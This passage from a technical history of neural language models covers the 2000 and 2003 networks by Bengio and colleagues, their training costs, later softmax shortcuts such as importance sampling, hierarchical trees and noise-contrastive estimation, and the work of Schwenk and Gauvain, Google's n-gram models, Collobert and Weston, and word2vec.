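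An equal mixture gives a word at least half the probability that the better of the two models gives it. It can therefore lose at most one bit on any word compared with the better model, but it can gain many bits over the worse one where that model fails badly. Bengio and colleagues concluded from the improvement that the network and the trigram model make errors in different places. A likely reason is that a table can store a fixed phrase exactly, while a small network tends to spread some probability over similar words, even where only one is right.

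Comparing a mixture with a single n-gram model also overstates the network's advantage somewhat. On Brown, the best network without mixing in the 2003 paper had a perplexity of 268, still 14% below the best n-gram model's 312. *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling* (Mnih and Hinton, 2007) points out that the 2003 paper gives only the mixture's score on AP News, so it is unknown whether the network alone would have beaten the five-word Kneser-Ney model there.

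### Too small for the larger corpora

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on other text, because it is learning quirks of those particular sentences. It underfits when it has not learned the regularities in its training text. More text or stronger regularization reduces overfitting, but more text alone does little for underfitting, which requires more units or more training.

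Overfitting was a problem on Brown. One of the 2003 networks had a perplexity of 175 on the training text and 276 on the test text. Bengio and colleagues stopped training when the validation score stopped improving, and used weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. Training text was scarce, at only 800,000 words, which would also explain why going from forty hidden units to eighty gained nothing.

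Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2000 that "for the larger corpora, our networks still under-fit." They made it a priority to find ways to increase the network's capacity without lengthening training too much, so that it could handle hundreds of millions of words. On AP News in 2003, they saw no sign of overfitting after five epochs, even though the network had almost as many parameters as the corpus had words. They thought this might be because they had run so few epochs, but those five had taken three weeks on 40 processors.

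Later networks confirmed that more could be learned from the AP News text. Mnih and Hinton used the same training and test sets. Their model predicts a vector for the next word from a weighted combination of the context vectors, and gives high probability to words whose vectors match it. Without mixing, its perplexity was 117.0 with five words of context and 107.8 with ten, about as good as the 2003 mixture. The extra five words reduced perplexity by 8%, a much larger gain from context than the Brown experiments had suggested. In preliminary tests on 10 million words of the same corpus, Mnih and Hinton also saw no overfitting, and took this as a sign that models with more parameters might do better.

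Zhang, Mnih and Hinton (2008), in *Improving a statistical language model by modulating the effects of context words*, then added a hidden layer that adjusts how much each context word counts. In "was Tuesday. We gathered together", for instance, the words before the period should matter less for the prediction of "together" than those after it. With the context still at five words, perplexity fell as the hidden layer grew:

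| Hidden units | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| none | 117.0 |
| 100 | 113.9 |
| 200 | 107.3 |
| 300 | 105.9 |
| 500 | 104.3 |

The largest version reached 91.9 when mixed with a five-word Kneser-Ney model, compared with 109 for the 2003 mixture. Part of that difference may be due to the stronger n-gram model, since the 2003 paper describes mixing with the interpolated trigram. But Zhang and colleagues also beat the 2003 mixture without mixing. A neural network could therefore have gained more than the 0.1-bit lead of 2003 from 14 million words of news, even with five words of context.

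### No generated text and no tasks

Neither paper by Bengio and colleagues contains a sentence generated by the network, although it could have produced text in the same way as an n-gram model. Both papers score the network only on prediction. The 2000 paper left the model's usefulness for speech recognition, translation and information retrieval to future research. The 2003 paper reports no speech recognition results of its own and cites other researchers for them. Neither paper lists which words ended up with similar vectors, and examining the vectors was also left to future work.

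This was normal for a language modeling paper. Jurafsky and Martin recommend confirming an improvement in perplexity by testing the model inside a complete application, but they note that such tests are often very expensive, which made perplexity a convenient substitute.

A language model can get better at predicting text without getting better at a hard task. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 Transformers of various sizes and compared their prediction error with their results on 12 sets of test questions. On eight sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, results improved steadily as the error fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the error fell below a certain level, which was about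 the same for all four. The errors of the 2003 networks cannot be compared with these, because the text and the tokens were different.

Language tasks that a layperson would have recognized already existed. In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a question-answering contest at a conference called TREC-8. According to NIST's *Overview*, it was the first large evaluation of question answering that was not limited to one subject, and the most accurate systems answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly. The systems searched for answers in a fixed collection of documents, which NIST's *TREC-8 QA Data* (2002) describes along with the 200 test questions. The 2000 model instead predicted the next word, and it could not have taken part because most of the questions were too long for its context.

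The full list, *TREC-8 Questions*, includes "What is the name of the managing director of Apricot Computer?" A network with five words of context would have received only "managing director of Apricot Computer". Of the 200 questions, 29 have five words or fewer. Bengio and colleagues treated punctuation marks as words, so their count would shorten the context to "director of Apricot Computer?" and leave only ten questions that fit.

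"When did Nixon die?" is one of the ten, but it fits in the context only until the answer begins. Suppose the network starts correctly with "On April 22". Each new word pushes the oldest one out, so when the network has to predict the year, after the comma, its input is "? On April 22 ,". "Nixon" and "die" are gone, and the network would have to guess the year from the month and day alone.

Instructions have the same problem. "Translate the following sentence into French:" takes up seven places, counting the colon, before the sentence to be translated begins. People also get current models to do a task by giving them worked examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", where the next word should be "late". The last five tokens of this are ": short, early:", which don't include a complete pair of opposites. The Hansard network's eight-word context would have had room for one pair, as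 long as each item was a single word.

Some factual prompts do fit in the network's input. "The capital of France is" has five words, and a network could in principle have stored the answer in its parameters during training. A network trained on AP News could not, because of how the text was prepared. Bengio and colleagues reduced the vocabulary from 148,721 words to 17,964 by replacing numbers with special symbols and proper nouns with another symbol. "France" and "Paris" both became that same symbol, so the network could at best predict that some name would come next. "When did Nixon die?" and "When did Beethoven die?", both on the TREC-8 list, would have been identical inputs.

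## What training cost and how researchers tried to cut it

Forty processors spent three weeks training the network on the AP News text. Nearly all of that time went into the output layer, because the network had to score all 17,964 words in its vocabulary for each word of text it learned from.

### A score for every word

Bengio and colleagues counted the multiply-adds that the AP News network performs for each prediction. A multiply-add multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running sum. Each of the 17,964 words in the vocabulary has 561 output parameters, so the output layer takes about 10.08 million multiply-adds. The hidden layer takes 60 × 501, or about 30,000, so the output layer accounts for 99.7% of the arithmetic.

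An n-gram model has no such cost, because its probabilities already sum to one when the counting is finished.

### Splitting the vocabulary among processors

Bengio and colleagues first tried computers whose processors share one memory. Each processor worked on a different part of the text and updated the common parameters. In the first version, a processor had to wait whenever another was writing to the same parameters, and the processors spent most of their time waiting. They then let all processors write at any time. Some updates overwrote others, but this did not seem to slow learning. Large computers of this kind were very expensive, and their processors tended to be slower than mainstream ones.

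A cluster was faster. It had 32 machines with two 1.2 GHz Athlon processors each, joined by a fast network. These machines had no common memory, and sending almost 100 megabytes of parameters between them after every word would have taken too long. Bengio and colleagues therefore divided up the vocabulary. With 40 processors, each one handled about 450 words and updated the output weights for those words only. For every word of the text, the program went through these steps:

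1. Each processor looks up the context words' vectors and computes the hidden layer. All 40 do the same work here, but it is cheap.
2. Each processor computes the scores of its own 450 words, raises e to the power of each score and adds up the results.
3. The processors exchange these sums. Their total is the denominator of the softmax.
4. Each processor computes the gradients for its own words and updates their weights.
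5. The processors add together their contributions to the gradients for the 60 hidden units and the 500 numbers in the context vectors. Each then updates its own copy of the rest of the network.

The processors exchanged only a few hundred numbers per word, and communication took just a fifteenth of the total time.

### How much arithmetic the run took

Bengio and colleagues did not give a total for the AP News run, but their figures are enough for an estimate. Computing the scores takes about 10.1 million multiply-adds per word. Carrying the gradients back to the hidden units and word vectors takes about as many again, and so does updating the weights. Each multiply-add is two FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), and five epochs of 14 million words make 70 million predictions:

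10.1 million × 3 × 2 × 70 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Over the three weeks, or about 1.8 million seconds, the cluster averaged about 2.3 billion FLOP per second and processed 39 words of text per second. Each processor averaged 58 million FLOP per second. At 1.2 billion clock cycles per second, that is about one operation every 20 cycles, although a chip of this type could in principle complete at least one per cycle.

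Memory access was probably a large part of why training was slow, and Bengio and colleagues named it as a limiting factor. At eight bytes per weight, each processor's share of the output layer took up about two megabytes, but its fast memory held only a few hundred kilobytes. The processor therefore had to fetch its weights from slower main memory for every word of text, and it used each weight for only a few operations.

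A current accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, could do the work of the whole training run in about 42 seconds if it sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. To reach that speed, it would have to process many words together, fetching each weight once for the whole group. Updating the weights after every word, as the 2003 program did, would take much longer.

At 39 words per second, the cluster would have needed about five months for one pass through 500 million words, the scale Bengio and colleagues hoped to reach.

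### Few runs on the larger corpus

The 2003 paper compares five networks on Brown but reports only one on AP News. By the same counting, the Brown network that needed the most computation took about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the AP News run took 18 times as much. Bengio and colleagues also had to choose training settings with little testing. They picked the initial learning rate after a few trials on a tiny data set, and the weight decay after a few more trials.

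As a result, most of the evidence on how to build such a network came from the small Brown corpus, where using more than five words of context or forty hidden units had gained almost nothing. Finding out in 2003 that more of both helped on AP News would have taken several more, longer runs. Going from 60 hidden units to 500 would have added about 80% to the arithmetic and lengthened training from three weeks to more than five.

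### Short lists

In 2000, Bengio and colleagues were already reducing computation by having the network score only a short list of possible next words. These were the words their trigram model rated most probable after the two preceding words. The trigram model also set the list's total probability, which the network divided among the words on it. If the total is 0.9 and the network gives "dog" a fifth of it, the probability of "dog" is 0.18. Words not on the list keep their trigram probabilities.

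With this method, the network cannot correct the trigram model's worst mistakes. A word that never followed the two preceding words in the corpus is likely to be missing from the list, even though knowledge of similar words should help most in such cases. Bengio and colleagues did not report how long their lists were or how much time the lists saved.

Schwenk and Gauvain (2005), in *Training Neural Network Language Models On Very Large Corpora*, had the network predict the same list of words in every context. Their speech recogniser for French broadcast news had a vocabulary of 65,301 words, and the list contained only the 8,192 most frequent, which cut the output layer to an eighth of its size. Those words accounted for about 85% of the probabilities needed for recognition, and a back-off model supplied the rest. They also passed several examples through the network at once, which let the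 processor use faster routines.

Even so, Schwenk and Gauvain estimated that one epoch on their 508 million words of newspaper text would take more than 12 days, which they called "not very practicable". They instead drew a new random sample from the large corpora for each epoch, which cut the time to about 12 hours. Training time also limited the size of the network, because it grew almost in proportion to the number of hidden units. To test 1,000 hidden units, they combined two separate networks with 400 and 600.

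### Importance sampling

The short list changes the model, whereas sampling keeps the model and approximates the training step. The exact gradient has two parts:

∂ log P(correct word) / ∂θ = ∂y(correct word) / ∂θ − Σ P(k) × ∂yₖ / ∂θ

Each training step raises the score of the correct word, which takes little computation. It also lowers the score of every word in the vocabulary in proportion to that word's probability, which requires a sum over the whole vocabulary. This sum is a weighted average, so it can be estimated from a sample. In *Quick Training of Probabilistic Neural Nets by Importance Sampling*, Bengio and Senécal (2003) estimated it from a few randomly drawn words.

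Ideally the program would draw words according to the network's own probabilities, but computing those is the very step it needs to avoid. It draws them according to their frequency in the corpus instead, and corrects for the difference by giving each drawn word a weight:

weight = e^(score) / frequency

Suppose the program draws "of" and "cat". "Of" makes up 4% of the corpus and has an e^(score) of 2, so its weight is 2/0.04, or 50. "Cat" makes up 0.1% and has an e^(score) of 1, so its weight is 1,000. After the program divides both weights by their total, 1,050, "cat" accounts for 95% of the estimate. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 1.1, so the two words are hardly better than a sample of one. Bengio and Senécal's program kept drawing words until the effective sample size reached a target, and returned to the full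 calculation if that took too many words.

As training proceeds, the network's predictions move further from plain word frequencies, so the weights on the samples become more uneven and the program needs more samples. Senécal and Bengio (2003), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, therefore drew words from a bigram model that they kept adjusting to follow the network. On the Brown corpus, with one 2 GHz Pentium 4 processor, the full calculation took 113 days to reach its lowest perplexity. The sampling version reached the same perplexity in 26 hours, about 100 times faster. They reported a 19-fold speed-up for the earlier version, which used fixed word frequencies.

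The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the network was a variant of the cycling design, which runs once for every candidate word. With 14,847 words in the vocabulary, one prediction takes up to 144 million multiply-adds. A direct network with vectors and a hidden layer of the same size would need about 1.2 million. The direct design would have avoided most of the 113 days, even without sampling.

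Senécal and Bengio had trouble spreading training with sampling over several machines, because exchanging gradients took up to 60% of the time for backpropagation. Sampling also speeds up only training, so a program that needs the actual probability of a word still has to compute every score.

### A tree of words

Morin and Bengio (2005), in *Hierarchical Probabilistic Neural Network Language Model*, replaced the single choice among all words with a series of two-way choices along a tree that has a word at the end of each path. A word's probability is the product of the probabilities of the turns that lead to it. If the path to "cat" is left, right, left, and the network gives these turns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of "cat" is 0.36. The two probabilities at each fork sum to one, so the probabilities of all words do too, and the program does not have to compute the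 large sum in the softmax. With 17,964 words, a balanced tree takes only 14 or 15 turns to reach a word.

Morin and Bengio built their tree from WordNet, a database of word meanings compiled by experts. On a corpus of about a million words, the tree made the network more than 100 times faster, but the network predicted words considerably worse than the ordinary neural model did.

In 2008 Mnih and Hinton, in *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model*, built better trees without expert knowledge. They first trained a network on a random tree. From this network they computed a vector for each word that summarized the contexts in which it occurs, and they split the vocabulary into two groups with similar vectors, then split each group again, and so on. A word that fitted both groups about equally well could go into both. They tested the trees on the AP News text of the 2003 paper, with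 five words of context:

| Model | Perplexity | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 117.0 | 6,420 |
| Random tree | 151.2 | 4 |
| Balanced tree built from vectors | 131.3 | 4 |
| Tree with some words in several places | 123.3 | 7 |
| Four such trees combined | 112.1 | 32 |
| Five-word Kneser-Ney model | 123.2 | – |

The four combined trees predicted better than the full softmax and trained 200 times faster, cutting the time per epoch from four and a half days to half an hour.

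The table also shows how much the choice of tree matters. A word can never be more probable than the branch it is on, so the network has to predict the early branches well. This is easier if each branch holds words with similar uses than if it holds a random mixture.

Once the output layer was faster, combining the five context vectors would have become the bottleneck. This took 5 × 100 × 100 = 50,000 multiply-adds in the original model, compared with about 1,400 for the left-or-right decisions in a balanced tree. Mnih and Hinton simplified this step, reducing it to 500 multiply-adds. They acknowledged that this made the model slightly less powerful, but thought the faster training more than made up for it.

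### Telling real words from noise

In 2012, neural language models were still far less common than n-gram models. Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, blamed long training times, which ran to weeks even for moderately sized corpora. They had tried importance sampling to speed up the process, but training broke down in virtually all of their experiments because a few weights became extremely large.

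Their alternative, noise-contrastive estimation, trains the network on a yes-or-no question. For each real next word, the program draws k "noise" words according to their frequency in the corpus. The network then has to tell the real word from the noise. If P(w) is the probability that the network gives a word in this context, and N(w) is the word's frequency, the probability that the word is real is:

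P(w) / (P(w) + k × N(w))

Suppose k is 25 and "purred" makes up one word in 10,000. If the network gives "purred" a probability of 0.02 after "the cat", the formula gives 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0025), or about 0.89. If the network gives it a probability of only 0.0001, the result is about 0.04. Training raises this result for real words and lowers it for noise words.

Computing a word's probability, P(w), normally requires the full softmax. Mnih and Teh instead used e^(score) without dividing by its sum over the vocabulary, and found that the models were just as good. They believed the network had enough parameters to learn scores that make this sum close to one. The corrections for individual words have weights between 0 and 1, so no single noise word can dominate, as one can in importance sampling.

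They tested the method on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus with 930,000 words for training and a vocabulary of 10,000. Full training took 21 hours and reached a perplexity of 163.5. With 25 noise words, training took 1.5 hours and reached 163.1. A single noise word gave a worse perplexity of 192.5. Each update should have been about 45 times faster, but the method needed about twice as many epochs and its code was less well optimized, so training was 14 times faster overall.

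Mnih and Teh could then train larger models on 47 million words with a vocabulary of almost 80,000, in one to two days each on a single processor core. They tested these models on 1,040 sentences, each with a missing word and five candidates to fill it. A model with two words of context and 100 numbers per word chose correctly 41.5% of the time, and one with ten words of context and 300 numbers per word reached 54.7%. The best n-gram model got 39.1%, and people can get over 90%.

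### The shortcuts compared

These speed-ups come from different networks, corpora and computers, so the numbers don't show which method is best. Chen, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models*, tested the methods on one graphics processor, using networks like the 2003 model that could have more layers. Their tree had only two levels, so the network chose a group of words and then a word within it. They trained for one day on the Penn Treebank and for one week on a news corpus of 799 million words with a vocabulary of 793,000. The speeds are for the news corpus.

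| Method | Words per second in training | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, large news corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 510 | 123.8 | 108.3 |
| Sampling | 1,060 | 124.2 | 101.0 |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | 4,520 | 143.1 | 104.7 |
| Two-level tree | 12,650 | 138.2 | 85.2 |
| Five-word Kneser-Ney model | – | 141.2 | 70.3 |

On the small corpus, the full softmax had time to learn, and none of the shortcuts in the table predicted better. On the large corpus, it processed less than half of the text in a week, while the tree went through all of it more than nine times. The tree therefore predicted much better there, even though it is less accurate than the full softmax when both have enough time to train. But after a week of training, no network on its own predicted better than the n-gram model.

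The speed-ups also disappeared when Chen and colleagues used the trained networks to find the most probable next word. Every method in the table then had to score the whole vocabulary, and all ran at 510 words per second. The tree can still be faster when a speech recogniser needs only the probability of a particular word.

Binary trees like Morin and Bengio's run inefficiently on graphics processors. In *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs*, Grave, Joulin and colleagues (2017) found that these chips take about as long to compute a few scores as to compute 50. Their version therefore scores the most frequent words directly, as in a short list, and puts the rare ones into a few large groups. It was two to ten times faster than the full softmax and almost as accurate.

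## What the 2000s did with the idea

Speech recognition was probably the first practical use of the 2000 model. In 2002 Holger Schwenk and Jean-Luc Gauvain began using a network of this type to transcribe telephone conversations. Such speech is hard for n-gram models because it differs from newspaper text, and someone has to transcribe the calls before a program can count the words in them.

### Re-ranking a recogniser's candidates

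Schwenk and Gauvain (2003), in *Using continuous space language models for conversational speech recognition*, used the network only at the last step. The recogniser first searched with other, faster models and kept its best candidates in a lattice, a diagram in which possible sentences share their common parts. The network then gave the words in the lattice new probabilities, and the recogniser chose again among the candidates.

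Suppose a recording fits "the puppy slips" 1.5 times as well as "the puppy sleeps". If neither phrase occurs in the corpus and the two verbs are equally common, an n-gram model rates them about equally and the recogniser outputs "slips". A network that has learned to treat "puppy" like "dog" might make "sleeps" five times as probable as "slips", which outweighs the better acoustic fit of "slips". But the network can only choose among the candidates that the first search kept in the lattice, so it cannot recover "sleeps" if that search dropped it.

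On telephone speech, the network cut word errors by more than 0.4% compared with a carefully tuned back-off model. If that figure is in percentage points, as is usual in the field, the network made about four fewer errors per thousand words. In 2005 Schwenk and Gauvain reported reductions of up to 0.9 percentage points on French broadcast news and on English and Spanish parliamentary speeches. They chose these tasks because less text was available for them than for English broadcast news, where recognisers already got more than 90% of the words right.

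Schwenk and Gauvain (2004), in *Neural network language models for conversational speech recognition*, recommended the approach for tasks with very little suitable text, and tested it on corpora of 7 million words and up. The recommendation fits the 2003 results, in which the network's lead over the best n-gram model was much larger on the small Brown corpus than on AP News. Neural language models thus came to look like a remedy for a shortage of text. But the networks were too small, and trained too briefly, to make full use of a large corpus, so their smaller lead there did not show that more text was of little use to them.

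### Two trillion tokens without a network

Google's translation researchers counted n-grams instead of training a neural network, and they used as much text as they could get. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues used up to two trillion tokens, about 140,000 times as much text as the AP News network was trained on. The 2003 cluster, at 39 words per second, would have taken about 1,600 years to make one pass through that much text.

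With so much text, even smoothing was a problem. Kneser-Ney smoothing needs extra counts and has to make the probabilities sum to one, which is awkward when the counts are spread over many machines. Brants and his colleagues used a cruder formula that they called Stupid Backoff. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) also explained it in a patent application with the same title as the paper. For three-word sequences it is:

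S(w | u v) = (times "u v w" occurs) / (times "u v" occurs), if "u v w" occurs

S(w | u v) = 0.4 × S(w | v), if it does not

If "v w" does not occur either, the program uses the word's share of the whole corpus and multiplies by 0.4 again. The patent application suggests using 0.4 as the penalty at every step, and also describes ways to calculate different penalties.

In the four-sentence corpus about dogs and cats, "chased the girl" never occurs, but "girl" follows "the" two times in seven. Its score after "chased the" is therefore 0.4 × 2/7, or 0.114. "Dog", "cat" and "ball" still score 1/3 each, since the formula doesn't lower the scores of sequences that have occurred. The scores of all the words and the end marker add up to 1.22, so they are not probabilities. This matters little in translation, where the program only has to compare candidates.

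MapReduce, a Google system for running one program on a large cluster, makes it easy to split the counting among machines. Suppose three machines hold the texts "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose". Each machine lists its words with a 1 beside each, and other machines collect all the entries for the same word and add them up, which gives 4 for "rose" and 2 for "is". Longer sequences are counted the same way. The program assigns them to machines by their first two words, so the counts of "a rose" and "a rose is" end up on the same machine, which can then divide the second count by the first.

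Using the model was harder. Translating one sentence takes about 100,000 n-gram look-ups, according to Chelba's 2011 slides, *Voice Search Language Modeling*. Requesting them one by one over the network, at 7 milliseconds each, would take 700 seconds. Google's program sent them in 25 batches of 4,000, which took less than a second.

Machine translation improved steadily with more text. The usual measure is BLEU, which compares word sequences in a machine translation with those in human translations of the same text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Monz (2011), in *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models*, summarised Google's result as a gain of about 0.5 points for each doubling of news text and 0.15 points for each doubling of general web text. Going from a billion to a trillion words of web text takes ten doublings, so it would add about 1.5 points. For comparison, Monz's baseline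 system for Arabic scored about 46.

### What the tables still could not do

Monz also reported that a system with a language model built from 630 million tokens produced "the background of press statements of controversial and accused him". It should have written "controversial press statements", but that sequence did not occur in the news text. The text had many other examples of adjectives before nouns, and a table of word sequences could not apply them to this phrase.

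A larger corpus may well contain "controversial press statements", which would fix this sentence but not the general problem. A table of five-word sequences from the web would probably continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris", because many people have written exactly that. It would help little with "the city where the French government sits is". The last four words, "French government sits is", hardly ever occur together, so the program shortens the context until it finds a match, perhaps with only "is" left.

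Google's models therefore show that enormous amounts of text and many machines were not enough by themselves. The models improved translation, but their design gave them no way to follow an instruction or answer an unfamiliar question. They are weaker evidence about whether the short context or the lack of generalization between similar words mattered more, because their tables had both limitations.

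*Infini-gram* (2024) describes an n-gram model built from a trillion tokens with no upper limit on n, and uses it to analyse text and improve the predictions of neural models. The model can use a long context, but only when the same words occur in the corpus.

### How much text researchers could get

Few research groups had Google's text, but most could get far more than the networks of 2000 and 2003 had used. In the blog post *using google as language model*, Yuret (2006) put a typical novel at 200,000 words and a year of the *Wall Street Journal* at 20 million. Gigaword, a collection of news reports, had about a billion words. The English Wikipedia text that Collobert and Weston (2008) collected for *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* had 631 million.

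| Text | Approximate number of words |
|---|---|
| Typical novel | 200,000 |
| Brown corpus | 1.2 million |
| AP News, training text of 2003 | 14 million |
| One year of the *Wall Street Journal* | 20 million |
| French Hansard, training text of 2000 | 32 million |
| English Wikipedia, 2008 | 631 million |
| Gigaword | 1 billion |
| Web pages behind Google's public n-gram counts, 2006 | 1 trillion |
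| Google's largest translation corpus, 2007 | 2 trillion |

The amount of available text varied by type. In a lecture, Koehn (2006) estimated that some language pairs had hundreds of millions of words of translated text. A person who reads 10,000 words a day reads about 300 million in a lifetime, so computers would soon have more translated text than anyone could read. Transcribed speech was scarcer, often only a few million words.

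In 2006 Google also gave outside researchers counts of word sequences from a trillion tokens of web text. The sequences were up to five words long, and the release did not include the text they came from. The counts were ideal for n-gram models. A neural network could have learned from them too, but only with four words of context.

By the middle of the decade, a university group could get about a billion words of continuous text to train on, about 70 times as much as the AP News network had used. One pass through it would have taken the cluster used for the 2003 paper about ten months, so for written English, processing the text was harder than finding it.

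### Collobert and Weston's real and fake sentences

Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, then at NEC Labs in Princeton, wanted good word vectors and had no need for next-word probabilities. This allowed them to drop the softmax. Their network read eleven words from Wikipedia and gave the whole stretch a single score. The program then replaced the middle word with a random one and scored the fake version. The training error was:

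max(0, 1 − score of the real text + score of the fake text)

If the real text scores 2.3 and the fake 1.8, the error is 0.5, and training pushes the scores apart. If the fake scores 0.9, the real text leads by more than 1, so the error is zero and nothing changes. Each step needs two scores, whereas a full softmax would need one for each of the 30,000 words in the dictionary.

Training took about a week on one computer. Collobert and Weston called the result a language model, but it could not easily have generated a sentence because it gave no probabilities and needed five words on each side of the word it was scoring.

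The vectors looked very good. The nearest neighbors of "France" were Spain, Italy, Russia and Poland, and those of "Xbox" were the PlayStation and Dreamcast consoles. Collobert and Weston wrote that Bengio and his colleagues had never obtained good vectors, perhaps because their network used only the preceding words. The training text may also have mattered, since the Wikipedia text was 45 times as long as the AP News text, in which "France" and "Spain" had been the same symbol. Bengio and his colleagues had not published any lists of neighbors, so it is hard to know how good their vectors were.

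Collobert and Weston then used the vectors in a network for semantic role labeling, the task of marking who did what to whom. In "John ate the apple", "John" is the eater and "the apple" is what he ate. People had labeled only about a million words for this task. With vectors of 50 numbers, the network labeled 17.3% of words wrongly when it trained on this task alone. When it started from the Wikipedia vectors and continued to train on both tasks, the error fell to 14.3%. Their 2007 network had an error of 16.4%. A leading system by other researchers had an error of 16.5% and relied on a grammatical analysis of each sentence, which the new network did not need.

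Plain text helped more than any of the extra labeled data. Adding part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) lowered the error only to 16.6%, and adding pairs of related words from the WordNet database lowered it to 15.2%. Easier tasks had less room for improvement. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, training on several tasks together lowered the error from 2.95% to 2.91%.

A network had thus learned from unlabeled text and used the result for a different task, but only the table of word vectors carried over. Each task had its own layers for combining words, so what the network had learned about combining them on Wikipedia was not reused.

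In a 2018 interview published by Facebook, where both later worked, the two researchers recalled that it took six months to get the language model to work. The breakthrough came from a run they had left on a machine for two months and almost forgotten. Normally they would have given up after two weeks. The word vectors were the part that excited people, but many language researchers disliked the approach, which threatened their work on designing features by hand. An earlier paper by the pair collected only 68 citations in ten years.

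### word2vec drops the hidden layer

A team at Google simplified the network further in 2013. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced two ways of learning word vectors, now known by the name of their software, word2vec. They started from the cost of one training example in a network like the 2000 model:

N × D + N × D × H + H × V

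Here N is the number of context words, D the numbers per word vector, H the hidden units and V the size of the vocabulary. In one of their comparisons N was 8, D and H were 640, and V was 82,000. The last term, the output layer, then comes to 52 million. A tree of words replaces V with its base-2 logarithm, about 16, and shrinks that term to about 10,000. The middle term, the hidden layer, is now the largest at 3.3 million, so Mikolov and his colleagues removed the hidden layer:

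N × D + D × log₂V

This comes to about 16,000, which is 1/200 of the computation needed with the tree alone and less than 1/3,000 of that needed with the original design.

The first method, the continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW), predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors for the four words before it and the four words after it. Averaging discards word order, so "dog bites" and "bites dog" give the same input. The second method, skip-gram, predicts each of the words near a given word. Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that such models might represent the data less precisely than a neural network with a hidden layer, but they could learn from much more text.

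To test the vectors, the team wrote 19,544 analogy questions, such as "What is to *small* as *biggest* is to *big*?" The program computes

vector("biggest") − vector("big") + vector("small")

and answers with the word whose vector is closest to the result, leaving out the three words in the question. Only an exact match counts, so a synonym is wrong. With the same 320 million words of training text and 640 numbers per word, the scores were:

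| Source of the vectors | Questions about meaning | Questions about grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Network like the 2000 model | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

Mikolov's earlier recurrent network had taken eight weeks to train on one processor. CBOW took a day to train on 783 million words and skip-gram took three days, both with vectors half as long as the recurrent network's. Mikolov and colleagues later released a faster version that could process billions of words an hour.

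Their results also show how much scale mattered. With CBOW, on questions about common words, they varied the amount of text and the length of the vectors:

| Numbers per word | 24 million words | 783 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4% | 23.2% |
| 600 | 24.0% | 50.4% |

Increasing the length of the word vectors and the amount of training data together helped far more than increasing either alone. Mikolov and colleagues remarked that researchers commonly trained on large corpora with vectors that were too short.

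The older design also benefited from more text. Other groups had trained neural language models on 37 million words, and their vectors of 50 numbers scored 2% to 6% on the questions. The Google team trained a network like the 2000 model on 6 billion words, and its vectors of the same length scored 43%. The networks differed in other ways, so the extra text may not explain the whole gap. But the result is evidence against the idea that neural models were mainly useful when text was scarce.

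But training that full next-word network took a lot of computation, which made it a poor choice for anyone who only wanted word vectors. The largest version, with 100 numbers per word, took 14 days on about 180 processor cores and scored 51% on the questions. Skip-gram vectors ten times as long scored 66% after two and a half days on 125 cores, an eighth of the computation.

The simpler model was worse at using context. On the test of 1,040 sentences with a missing word, skip-gram chose the right word 48% of the time, compared with about 55% for both Mnih and Teh's language model and a combination of recurrent networks. In a second paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) noted that word vectors ignore word order and cannot represent idiomatic phrases. The meaning of "Air Canada", for instance, does not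 follow from "air" and "Canada". They found common phrases and gave each its own vector, but this method does not extend to new sentences.

### What counted as progress

Researchers used a different measure for each of these uses, such as word errors in speech recognition, BLEU in translation, and analogies or labeling errors for word vectors. In every case they were evaluating the language model, or the vectors taken from it, as a component of something else, so they could improve all of these scores without having a model write a paragraph.

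The 6-billion-word network had over 400 times as much training text as the AP News network. It was a next-word model and could have produced text, but Mikolov and colleagues report only how well its vectors solved analogies. With about eight words of context, it would hardly have written anything coherent, but given the paper's purpose, they had no reason to check.

Larger n-gram tables kept improving results on these measures. Chelba's *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (2017) compared Google's n-gram models for speech recognition. Perplexity fell from 190 with 15 million n-grams to 108 with 12.7 billion, and word errors also fell. A new method had to compete with models of that size. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) called n-gram models "entrenched" and described the work of scaling up a new algorithm as a significant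 barrier to entry.

In translation, the tables still did better a year later. *Pragmatic Neural Language Modelling in Machine Translation* (2014) compared them with neural models at different sizes. The neural models were much smaller, at about 400 megabytes against 12 gigabytes for a five-word table, but the best back-off models translated better than even the largest neural ones. The paper predicted only modest gains from making the neural models larger.

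Some researchers had larger ambitions. Collobert and Weston recalled in 2018 that they went into language research because they dreamed of talking to their computers. But in 2008 they could measure only the share of words their network labeled correctly, and ten years later they still counted dialogue and question answering among the problems left to solve.

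## Recurrent networks from 2010 to 2016

Unlike the 2000 model, a recurrent network such as Elman's of 1990 has no fixed limit on its context. It computes its hidden units from the current word and from their own previous values:

h(t) = tanh(d + Hx(t) + Rh(t−1))

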